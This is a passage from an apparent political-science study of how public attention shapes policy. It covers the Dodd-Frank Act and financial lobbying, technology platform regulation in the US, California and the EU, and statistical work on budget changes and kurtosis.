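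The financial regulation community was less closed than the British fire service. Banks in New York competed with exchanges in Chicago, and agencies tried to take over one another's jurisdiction. Warnings were also public. The investor Warren Buffett called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction" in 2003, and official reports pointed out gaps between the regulators well before the crash. The community stayed closed more because of a shared belief and outsiders' lack of interest than because of secrecy.

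### The bailouts

In October 2008 Congress authorised the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on assets damaged by the mortgage collapse. Unemployment rose from 4.5 per cent in the spring of 2007 to 10.1 per cent in October 2009. Taxpayers were now rescuing the banks, so even people who knew nothing about derivatives had a reason to care about derivatives regulation.

President Obama's administration relied on well-connected advisers and did not set out to break up the old community. The reforms it proposed in June 2009 kept most of the existing agencies. Woolley and Ziegler call what followed "two-tiered politics", in which leaders of both parties tried to stay on good terms with the financial elite while satisfying popular anger at it.

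The fight over the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act drew in a wide range of groups. Of the 788 organisations that registered to lobby on it, only 36 per cent came from the mainstream financial sector. But many of the newcomers were businesses that wanted less regulation. Caterpillar, IBM and Boeing, for example, used derivatives to manage ordinary business risks and objected to new rules on them. The general public paid much more attention to health care reform, which Congress was debating at the same time.

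Public anger had its clearest effect on a proposal by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Fed, to stop banks with government guarantees from speculating with their own money. An advisory group he headed proposed this in January 2009, but the idea made no progress for most of the year. Then Goldman Sachs, which had survived the crisis with government help, announced large bonuses, and White House polling found that the public thought Obama was too close to Wall Street. In January 2010 he endorsed it as "the Volcker Rule", over the objections of his Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner. By then ignoring the proposal had become politically riskier, though the arguments for it had hardly changed.

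### A new agency for consumers

The campaign for a consumer agency began with two articles that Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, published in 2007 and 2008, the second with a co-author. She argued that borrowers had much weaker protection than buyers of physical products, and proposed a commission to regulate financial products for safety. After the crash, Senate leaders put her on the panel that monitored the bailout. She became its chair and often criticized the Treasury on television. The Treasury was slow to accept her proposal. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner did not mention consumer issues when he testified on reform in March 2009, but the administration's plan in June included the agency.

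At almost the same time, consumer groups and labour unions announced a coalition called Americans for Financial Reform. It grew to more than 250 organisations, with a budget of about $1.5 million a year. Woolley and Ziegler call it the first cohesive voice from outside the industry in American financial politics. It appeared only nine months after Lehman's bankruptcy, much sooner than one would expect from the advocacy coalition framework. But the campaign was not entirely new, since Warren had been a prominent opponent of bankruptcy legislation in 2005.

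The financial industry fought hard against the proposed consumer protection agency once it took the idea seriously. A lobbyist for the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade association, said "our goal is to kill it", and AICGS's *Forging Legitimizing Coalitions* describes consumer protection as arguably the most contentious issue in the act. The opponents won several concessions. Lenders would not have to offer simple standard products that customers could compare, car dealers were exempt from the agency's oversight, and other regulators would still enforce the rules at banks with assets of $10 billion or less.

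The agency survived partly because the largest and most powerful firms made little of their money from ordinary borrowers and had less reason to fight it. The coalition therefore won its biggest victory on an issue that was not those firms' main concern, so the case is weaker evidence of what a similar coalition could achieve against an industry's main source of profit.

The act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and made it unusually hard to undo. It placed the bureau inside the Fed but gave the Fed no say over its work. The bureau's money came from the Fed, so opponents could not cut its funding through Congress's annual spending bills. It had a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Other financial regulators could suspend one of its rules only by a two-thirds vote. The bureau also brought new insiders into the field, starting with Warren, who set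 it up. Republicans and the industry kept her from becoming its first director.

### The Goldman Sachs hearing

By April 2010 the House had passed its bill, but Senate Republicans were blocking a vote on the Senate's version with a filibuster. The Democrats had 59 votes, one short of the 60 needed to end it. That month the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, charged Goldman Sachs with fraud over investments it had designed and sold.

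Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, chaired an investigations subcommittee with subpoena power. In an interview with Grossmann, Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee describe how he used this power. Goldman Sachs handed over about two million emails, apparently expecting that nobody would read them all. Levin's staff found messages about Timberwolf, a package of mortgage debt that the bank had sold to clients while reducing its own exposure to the mortgage market. One email called it a "shitty deal". At the hearing, Levin asked Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt about that email, and Viniar replied that it was unfortunate to have put that in an email.

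Most people could not have explained a package of mortgage debt, but they could understand that a bank had sold its clients something its own staff despised. Republican senators still thought the bill interfered too much with markets, but they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and they dropped the filibuster within days. *Banklash*, by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, states that the act passed only after intense media coverage of the hearing, and the paper's experiments in six countries suggest that such coverage increases public support for regulation.

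The hearing's effect is hard to isolate. Woolley and Ziegler give more credit to the SEC's fraud charges, which came shortly before it, and they note that polls in May showed strong support for stricter bank regulation. The charges and the hearing probably reinforced each other, in the way Baumgartner and Jones describe, since an enforcement agency and a Senate subcommittee were producing bad news about the same bank in the same month.

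Even with the publicity, the bill still needed a sixtieth vote in the Senate. To keep the support of Scott Brown, a Republican from Massachusetts, negotiators weakened the Volcker Rule so that banks could still invest up to 3 per cent of their core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds. An even less predictable event, a primary challenge from the left to Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas, shaped derivatives policy. She responded by proposing that banks move derivatives trading into separate companies without government backing. A softened version survived in the final act, which Obama signed on 21 July 2010.

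### Back to the specialists

Congress had settled the consumer bureau's structure and funding, but it left many of the most important choices on derivatives and bank capital to regulators. A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders, and it absorbs losses first. Dodd-Frank called for higher capital requirements at the largest firms but let regulators set the levels, alongside the international standards that central bankers and supervisors negotiate in Basel. Woolley and Ziegler call this kind of policy a realm of "the specialists' specialists". Most voters never hear about such negotiations, which gives business an advantage that political scientists call "quiet politics".

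Supporters of the Dodd-Frank Act could at least see who was lobbying, because several agencies began publishing logs of their meetings. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, counted contacts about the Volcker Rule between the signing of the act and October 2011, when the agencies proposed the rule's details.

| Who met the agencies | Meetings | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 | 78.2% |
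| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 7.8% |
| Industry associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7.1% |
| Public interest, labour and research groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| Senators Merkley and Levin, Paul Volcker, and their staff | 12 | 2.7% |
| Total | 449 | 100% |

JPMorgan Chase alone attended 27 meetings, almost as many as all the industry's likely opponents combined. The figures appear to count a joint meeting once for each organisation present, so the number of separate meetings was smaller on both sides.

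The public took part mostly by letter. Regulators received about 8,000 comments before they studied how to apply the rule, but 91 per cent were copies of one form letter organised by advocacy groups. Krawiec found that the other letters from citizens were mainly short and angry, while the industry sent detailed legal and technical arguments. The public's letters showed that people cared about the rule, but gave little help with the regulators' task of deciding which trades counted as speculation.

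Pagliari found a similar imbalance in a larger sample of 2,781 letters and 1,331 meetings on derivatives rules from 2010 to 2014. More than half of the participating organisations came from outside finance, yet financial firms and associations sent more than half of the letters and held roughly three-quarters of the meetings. Of the 20 most active organisations, only Better Markets, a campaign group, came from outside the industry.

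Counts of meetings measure how much organisations lobby, not whether they succeed. Two other studies come closer to measuring influence. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy* analyses more than 260,000 comments on Dodd-Frank rules and finds that wealthier organisations took part more often and had more success in changing the rules. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) examines how firms' share prices moved in the hours after regulators announced a rule and finds that private meetings were worth more to firms than public comments.

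In *After Dodd-Frank*, Ziegler and Woolley (2016) find that small advocacy groups did much better against the industry than theories of capture or business power predict. These groups kept attention on the reform's goals and supplied their own expertise. An earlier version of the article, with the same title, describes a "stability alliance" of such groups and their allies that kept the industry from dominating the rules as much as it had in earlier reforms. The industry may still have been the strongest participant, since this comparison is only with earlier reforms.

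Pagliari's explanation helps reconcile these findings. Regulators could hold their ground when business groups disagreed with one another, but they tended to give way when financial and non-financial firms wanted the same thing. They gave way, for example, on the definition of a dealer in swaps, a common type of derivative. Firms that count as dealers must register and follow stricter rules. Regulators first proposed to include firms that dealt in more than $100 million of swaps a year. Energy companies joined financial firms in objecting, and BP and Shell asked for a threshold of $3.5 billion. After a House committee approved a bill to narrow the definition, regulators set the threshold at $8 billion, more than twice what BP and Shell had requested.

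Regulators' own beliefs may help explain what they did, alongside public pressure and lobbying. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compares the rules for banks with those for asset managers between 2008 and 2018. He attributes differences in strictness to regulators' beliefs about the purpose of regulation, combined with concern for their reputations. If he is right, the crash may have changed policy partly by changing the minds of people inside the policy community. The Treasury did change its view of derivatives, acknowledging in 2009 that contracts meant to disperse risk had become a major source of contagion.

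### Is a crisis a bad time to legislate?

The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that the public pressure behind Dodd-Frank is a reason to distrust it. In her account, Congress reacts to a financial crisis by adopting whatever proposals are already available, even if they fit the problem badly. Financial markets change so unpredictably that any such law will have flaws, which the American system of checks and balances makes hard to fix. Each crisis therefore adds another layer of regulation. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* calls this an "Iron Law" and describes the result as a "one-way regulatory ratchet".

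Parts of Dodd-Frank fit the description. Few observers thought ordinary consumer lending was the main cause of the crash, yet the most prominent agency the law created regulates it. The Volcker Rule had not appeared in earlier American plans for reform. When Obama endorsed it, Chris Dodd, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained that it had come late, after the committee had held 52 hearings on reform in a year.

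But those 52 hearings are also evidence against the charge of haste. The act was signed nearly two years after Lehman's bankruptcy. An existing proposal may also be better thought out than a new one. Warren had published hers before the crash, and the Bush administration's Treasury had issued a plan for reorganising the regulators six months before Lehman failed.

Taub (2014), in *Regulating in the Light*, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Romano's. She found that reform was extremely slow and that many of the conditions behind the crash remained more than six years after it began. She recommends more publicity, through public hearings after a crisis.

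Testing Romano's argument also requires comparing crisis laws with those Congress passes in calm times. The 2000 ban on regulating derivatives followed years of expert discussion and no public outcry, yet it left regulators without authority over a market that became central to the crash. Specialists who all share the same belief can be as badly informed as an angry public. Romano is right that crisis laws contain mistakes. Her case is strongest on provisions that politicians added late for electoral reasons, but her claim that crisis laws are hard to undo has held up less well.

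### What survives in late 2026

The first big reversal came in December 2014, when Congress repealed most of Lincoln's provision on derivatives trading. The repeal took up 85 lines of a 1,603-page spending bill, and Citigroup had drafted more than 70 of them.

In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks. Dodd-Frank had imposed stricter supervision on every bank with more than $50 billion in assets, and the new law raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Culpepper treats this loosening as an example of the gradual undoing he expects after a scandal. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the change, failed in March 2023. The looser rules may have contributed to the failure, but the bank's managers had also made a large bet on long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The failure did not bring public attention back to its 2010 level, and Congress did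 not restore the old threshold.

The dispute over bank capital is again among specialists. In April 2026 Culpepper described the Trump administration as pushing back against the Basel requirements. Regulators can loosen many of those requirements without a new law.

The consumer bureau has been the hardest test of lock-in. Americans for Financial Reform, on its website, credits the bureau with making financial companies return more than $21 billion. The bureau's legal protections began to weaken in 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. In 2025 the second Trump administration tried to cut off the bureau's funding and dismiss most of its staff.

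Courts have blocked much of the Trump administration's effort to cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). An appeals court stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the bureau's workforce (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). In July the bureau and its union agreed to freeze layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). In September a third judge ruled that the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). Baumgartner and Jones's account of lock-in predicts this kind of defence.

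The bureau is nevertheless doing much less. On 1 December 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It has started one enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past. Almost 40 per cent of the staff retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026, which the court orders did not prevent.

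The president's nominee for director is Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One who was the bureau's deputy director during the first Trump administration. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee approved his nomination 13 to 11 along party lines, with Democrats objecting that he is too close to the industry. If the full Senate confirms him, he will decide whether to go ahead with the mass firings.

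The old financial community partly opened after the 2008 crisis, but by late 2026 it had recovered much of its control. It has not fully returned to its 2008 state, since federal agencies now regulate private derivatives and groups outside the industry have specialists who track the rules. But most of the people who write or negotiate those rules still come from the regulators and the firms. On consumer protection, reformers created a venue that the old community did not control. Their opponents have failed to abolish it but have run it since 2025.

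## Case history: large technology platforms after 2016

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act less than two years after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Large technology platforms such as Facebook, Google and Amazon have faced hostile attention since the 2016 presidential election, but Congress has passed very little law about them in those ten years. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an article from a company that sells privacy software, cites a professional association's count of 49 privacy proposals in the current Congress. Two had become law by September 2026, one on intimate images posted without consent and the other on home buyers' data.

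### How the image changed

Platform policy never had a closed policy community like the one around nuclear power. No agency was responsible for supervising platforms, and no friendly committee controlled the field. The federal government mostly left platforms alone. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Platforms had a very favourable policy image because their products were popular, mostly free and American.

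The platforms' image worsened after the 2016 election. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that posts from a Russian propaganda operation might have reached 126 million Americans. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained the data of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook put the number at up to 87 million. Most of them had never taken the quiz, because the app also collected data about the quiz-takers' friends. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress for two days that April.

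Journalists called the new mood the "techlash". In 2015, 71 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019 that share had fallen to 50 per cent, and the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17 to 33 per cent. These surveys can't separate the effect of Cambridge Analytica from that of other events in those four years, but *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler 2026) reports an experiment in which coverage of the scandal increased support for regulation.

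The public also wanted politicians to do more. Hendrix (2022), in *Survey*, describes a Gallup and Knight Foundation poll of 10,226 adults in the summer of 2021. Of those polled, 92 per cent were concerned about how technology companies used personal data, and 62 per cent thought elected officials paid too little attention to technology. Just after the poll ended, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents about the harm the company's products did, which led to another round of hearings.

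### Where the federal bills stopped

Congress considered many bills on privacy, competition and child safety. The main ones failed at different points.

| Bill | Furthest point | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | House committee approved it 53–2, July 2022 | Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected to its effect on California's law; Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, wanted stronger enforcement |
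| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (antitrust) | Senate committee approved it 16–6, January 2022 | The Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, never held a floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act | House committee scheduled a vote, June 2024 | House Republican leaders opposed it and the committee cancelled the vote |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 version | Senate passed it 91–3, July 2024 | House Republican leaders, citing free speech, never held a floor vote |
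| House child-safety package | House passed it 267–117, June 2026 | Senate sponsors rejected it as too weak |
| SECURE Data Act (privacy) | House subcommittee hearing, June 2026 | Democrats oppose its override of state laws |

Most of these bills had support from both parties, and none lost a floor vote. They usually died because a committee chair or chamber leader didn't schedule a vote. A leader can block a bill this way without a majority, and other members have no vote to explain to their constituents.

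Some of the people who blocked the bills were not allies of the industry. The 2022 privacy bill would have preempted, or overridden, most state privacy laws. Pelosi, a Californian, said it gave weaker protection than her state already had. California's success had therefore made a federal law harder to pass, because people in the most populous state could now lose protections under it.

The same dispute continues over the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans wrote. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that 22 states now have privacy laws and that the bill would override all state laws related to its provisions. Only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce it, so individuals could not sue. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the bill would stop Californians from deleting their information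 from all data brokers in one step. Some Republicans also had doubts, including Kat Cammack of Florida, who wanted companies to ask before sharing anyone's data. Under the bill, people would mostly have to opt out.

On child safety, almost everyone in Congress agrees that platforms should do more, but the two chambers want different laws. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains that the Senate bill would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The House package would require only "reasonable" policies, on a shorter list of harms that includes sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling. An industry source told Roll Call that companies were more familiar with the House's standard.

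Senator Richard Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The House passed it a week later. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill, as Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Each chamber has now voted overwhelmingly for a child safety bill that the other hasn't accepted, so members can tell voters that they acted.

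Congress moved quickly on one platform, TikTok. In March 2024 members introduced a bill to make its Chinese owner sell the app or lose access to the American market, and President Biden signed a version of it seven weeks later. The bill's supporters presented TikTok as a national security threat, and the bill became part of a foreign aid package that leaders of both parties wanted to pass. American platforms had no reason to fight a law aimed at their fastest-growing competitor.

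### California's ballot threat

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer with no background in privacy, had more success in California than privacy groups had in Congress. The state lets citizens put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. Mactaggart had the money to collect them, and he was already doing so when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Facebook had been helping to fund the campaign against his measure, but it withdrew in April 2018, the week Zuckerberg testified.

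Mactaggart offered to drop the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the deadline for withdrawing it. Both houses passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously that day, and the governor signed it within hours. In his interview with Grossmann, Pepper Culpepper says legislators expected the ballot measure to win and preferred a law of their own because they could amend it later. In the bargain, Mactaggart gave up his measure's right to sue over many kinds of violation and accepted a law that let people sue only over data breaches.

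Companies began trying to weaken the law almost immediately. Mactaggart responded with a second measure, more than 50 pages long, which about 56 per cent of voters approved in November 2020. It allows the legislature to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy, which is an unusually direct form of lock-in. It also set up a new state agency to enforce the rules.

The companies then turned to other states. According to Culpepper, Amazon wrote a much weaker privacy bill and gave it to a Virginia legislator, who introduced it. Virginia adopted its law in 2021 and many states followed, with Utah's and Iowa's among the weakest. These laws now help the case for a weak federal standard. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that supporters of the SECURE Data Act call it a commonsense extension of the nearly two dozen state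 laws. In Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026), Hawaii's consumer protection office objects that the bill would set a ceiling on what states can do.

### The European Union

Europe's privacy law is strict in good part because of when it was debated. In 2013 the European Parliament was considering the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and lobbyists were filling it with exceptions. Culpepper says that Google had more lobbyists on the bill than the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had officials. That June, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how closely large technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence. The public was angry, and members of the Parliament responded by making the bill much tougher.

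When Snowden's documents exposed the American government's spying, no privacy bill was moving through Congress. By the time officials in the Obama administration had written a proposal, the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, was trying to repair relations with the technology companies and insisted on consulting them closely. The result was too weak for privacy groups and too strong for the companies, and it never became law.

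The EU's later platform laws are broader. The Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from favouring their own services over competitors' and from combining people's data across services without consent. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to give researchers access to some of their data. The Commission proposed both laws in December 2020. In July 2022 the Parliament gave final approval to the Digital Markets Act by 588 votes to 11 and to the Digital Services Act by 539 to 54.

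Culpepper credits Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, with using the Cambridge Analytica scandal to push these laws through. The scandal can only be part of the explanation, because the Commission made its proposals almost three years later. Vestager's department had meanwhile fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases, and officials had concluded that such cases took too long to restore competition. EU officials also had an easier political task than their American counterparts because, as Culpepper and colleagues note, none of the giant companies is European.

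Enforcement has been cautious so far. In April 2025 the Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and Meta's fine was roughly 0.1 per cent. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million for the social network X, came that December. A month earlier the Commission had proposed loosening parts of the GDPR.

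### Courts and state attorneys general

American courts have done more than Congress to change what platforms do, partly because a lawsuit needs only a plaintiff and an existing law. The federal government's antitrust cases rely on statutes more than a century old. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and restricted its exclusive contracts. In April 2025 another judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of online advertising.

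The FTC's case against Meta, which also began in 2020, failed in November 2025. The FTC argued that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors. The market changed during the case, and Judge James Boasberg found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, if it ever did, because TikTok and YouTube now competed with it.

Lawsuits over harm to children have produced larger and faster results. The main obstacle was Section 230, which protects platforms from claims about users' posts. The New Mexico Department of Justice got around it by suing Meta over how it designed and maintained its products. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law at $5,000 each, a total of $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million to pay for measures against the harm.

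The next day in March, a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports. The jury awarded only $6 million, and Meta has appealed. But thousands of similar claims were pending, and The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the companies' theoretical liability was almost $400 billion.

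Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from these users and accept an independent auditor. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

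Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, and its shares rose on the news. Even the maximum averages only $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives as $201 billion.

Meta will pay more if companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms, and the daily limit will then also fall to one hour (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta has urged its rivals to adopt the same measures, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead.

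The New Mexico judge faced the same difficulty when the state asked him to make Meta remove autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, reports that the judge refused, partly because an order against one company could put it at an unreasonable disadvantage to its competitors. The judge wrote that features used across the industry needed action by the legislature or the executive. A campaigner quoted in Newsday similarly said of the settlement that permanent protections on every platform were "something only Congress can do".

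### Why Congress did so little

Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that platforms are powerful because people depend on them every day. Consumers who dislike a company may still side with it against a law that threatens a service they use. The industry evidently believed this, since it advertised against the 2022 antitrust bills with the slogan "Don't Break What Works" and warned people that they might lose Amazon Prime.

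The theory explains the industry's choice of message better than why some governments acted and others did not. Europeans and Californians use the same products, and their governments acted anyway. California voters approved the 2020 privacy measure. Most proposals also left the products intact, so users had little reason to choose between privacy and Instagram.

Party disagreement explains more of why bills failed, though only on some issues. In the Knight and Gallup poll, Republicans worried more about free expression and the power of technology companies, while Democrats worried more about misinformation and hate speech. No single view on who should decide what stays online had majority support. In 2021 Florida and Texas, both under Republican control, passed laws to stop platforms from removing certain political content, while many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more. In Schattschneider's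 terms, the public was angry at the same companies but divided over what the conflict was about. Child safety and privacy divided the parties much less, but bills on those subjects also failed.

Lobbying mattered, but companies also lobbied hard in Brussels and Sacramento and lost. They had an advantage in Washington because they didn't have to persuade a majority. A bill would fail if one leader or committee chair left it off the calendar, or if the two chambers kept disagreeing. EU laws also face many veto points, since they need the approval of the Parliament and a large majority of 27 national governments, so the number of veto points can't be the whole explanation. The procedures also differ, because the EU's institutions normally have to negotiate over a Commission proposal, whereas American leaders can ignore a bill until the Congress ends and it expires.

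The weaker state laws came too late to explain the early failures, since Virginia passed its law three years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They matter more now because they give Congress a weak model to copy and give companies a reason to want a single national rule.

### Was some of the inaction sound?

A law passed at the height of the anger might have been a bad one. Congress did pass a law in March 2018, with few votes against, that removed Section 230's protection from websites that knowingly helped sex trafficking. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once. Meanwhile, websites had closed their personal advertisements, and sex workers said they had lost a safer way to screen clients.

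Strict privacy rules also have drawbacks. Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR had driven about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps presumably existed to collect data, but the rules probably also deterred small developers who could have competed with the large platforms.

The most serious objection to the Senate's child-safety bill concerns free speech. A platform with a legal duty to prevent depression might remove anything sad, including posts that help teenagers. The New Mexico judge was similarly worried about changing how Meta presents content. Even Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), which calls Meta "a terrible company", warns supporters of the verdicts to think about what they are cheering for.

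Reformers had their own reasons to prefer no federal law to a weak one. A broad preemption law in 2022 might have ended some of the state efforts that later succeeded. Cantwell made this argument against the House package in June 2026, two months before the states reached their settlement, saying it would let companies get cases like those in New Mexico and California thrown out.

These arguments justify rejecting particular bills, but not leaving people in 28 states without a general privacy law for so long. They are also a poor defence of leaders who never let members vote. A floor debate could have examined the costs of the antitrust bills, for example.

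### When attention becomes law

Attention produced law where opponents of change stood to lose from inaction. If legislators in Sacramento had ignored Mactaggart, they would probably have ended up with a stricter law that they couldn't easily amend. Meta faced a jury and thousands more claims. Congress had no such deadline on privacy, and its failure to act left the companies with the rules they already had. Delay usually benefits platforms, whereas it helped opponents of nuclear power by making reactors more expensive.

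A written proposal also has to be ready, and its supporters have to agree on the remedy. The GDPR was already before the European Parliament when Snowden's documents appeared, and Mactaggart had a complete measure when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. After Haugen's leak, by contrast, Congress held hearings on a dozen problems and never settled which to deal with first.

*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that some senators have attached a child-safety measure to the defence bill, using the deadline of a bill that Congress passes every year. The measure would make it easier for victims of sexual exploitation to sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped their abusers. A separate bill on AI-generated sexual images passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House hadn't taken it up by mid-November.

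The lawsuits may also change what the companies want from Congress. When blocking a federal law meant there would be no law at all, they could oppose almost every bill with little risk. With claims continuing in many states, they could benefit greatly from a mild federal law that overrode state rules and limited lawsuits.

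## Statistical studies of attention, lobbying and policy change

Famous fights, such as those over nuclear power, Wall Street and the technology platforms, are a poor guide to ordinary ones. To learn how often attention changes policy, researchers need to study many issues, chosen without regard to their outcomes. They can draw these from government budgets, which record decisions on every subject every year, or from the registers in which American lobbyists report their work.

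### Budgets that jump

The budget test calculates the yearly percentage change in each spending category, pools the changes and plots how often each size occurs. Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* that budgets produce a narrow central peak and very long tails instead of a bell curve. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found this pattern in many Western democracies in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, though its details varied with each country's formal institutions.

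The usual measure of the pattern is kurtosis, which is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − mean)²]².

Raising deviations to the fourth power gives large ones far more weight than small ones, as a comparison of two ten-year series with the same variance shows.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly changes | Nine of 0, one of 10 | Alternating +3 and −3 |
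| Mean | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | (9 × 1 + 81) ÷ 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Fourth central moment | (9 × 1 + 6,561) ÷ 10 = 657 | 81 |
| Kurtosis | 657 ÷ 81 ≈ 8.1 | 81 ÷ 81 = 1 |

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Series A is what Baumgartner and Jones's threshold model would produce.

Baumgartner and co-authors (2009) found that, within each country they studied, kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions were harder to make, as their theory predicts. But a study of French budgets since 1815, summarised in *Comparative Studies*, found that even large constitutional changes had little effect on the overall distribution. The limits on what leaders can attend to may therefore matter more than the rules they work under, at least in France.

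None of this proves that public attention caused the jumps, since a war or a change in accounting could produce the same tail. Pooling categories can also create a tail by itself. Suppose changes in every category follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the categories and 10 in the other half. The pooled changes then have a kurtosis of about 5.9, even though no single category has a fat tail.

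Researchers also disagree about the measures. In series A, one year supplies 6,561 of the 6,570 points that go into the fourth moment, so a single odd budget can decide the result. Many scholars therefore use L-kurtosis, which works better with small samples, but Workman and Thomas (2024) note "ample debate" over whether it captures what the theory is about. Jones and colleagues described budget changes as following a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but other curves can look nearly straight on such a plot too. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* describes a 2020 article that warned against relying on these plots. Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones, who had both worked on the 2009 study, wrote that article with a third researcher. The dispute over the curve affects the claim that budget changes follow a power law, but not the finding that their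 distribution has long tails.

### What the agenda data leave out

Scholars have sorted decades of budgets, congressional hearings, laws and opinion polls into the same list of topics, so that they can compare what the public worries about with what the government does. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner and colleagues expected government activity to reflect public priorities most clearly where action is easy. They report that differences in friction, meaning how hard it is to act, account for most of the variation in how government activity follows public concern.

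A topic code records the subject of a decision but not its direction. The Dodd-Frank Act and the 2018 law that loosened it would both count as activity on banking. A count of hearings also doesn't show whether the committee was friendly. Keith Dowding, Andrew Hindmoor and Aaron Martin questioned in 2016 how much such data could establish about policy. Bryan Jones replied that the datasets are a system of measurement, which scholars can use whether or not they accept his theory. *Comparative Studies* also defends the data, on the grounds that rising government attention signals that serious policy change is likely. Both replies are reasonable, but a challenger needs to know which way the change will go. Somebody has to read the documents to find that out, as Baumgartner and Jones did when they coded the tone of press coverage.

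### A random sample of lobbying

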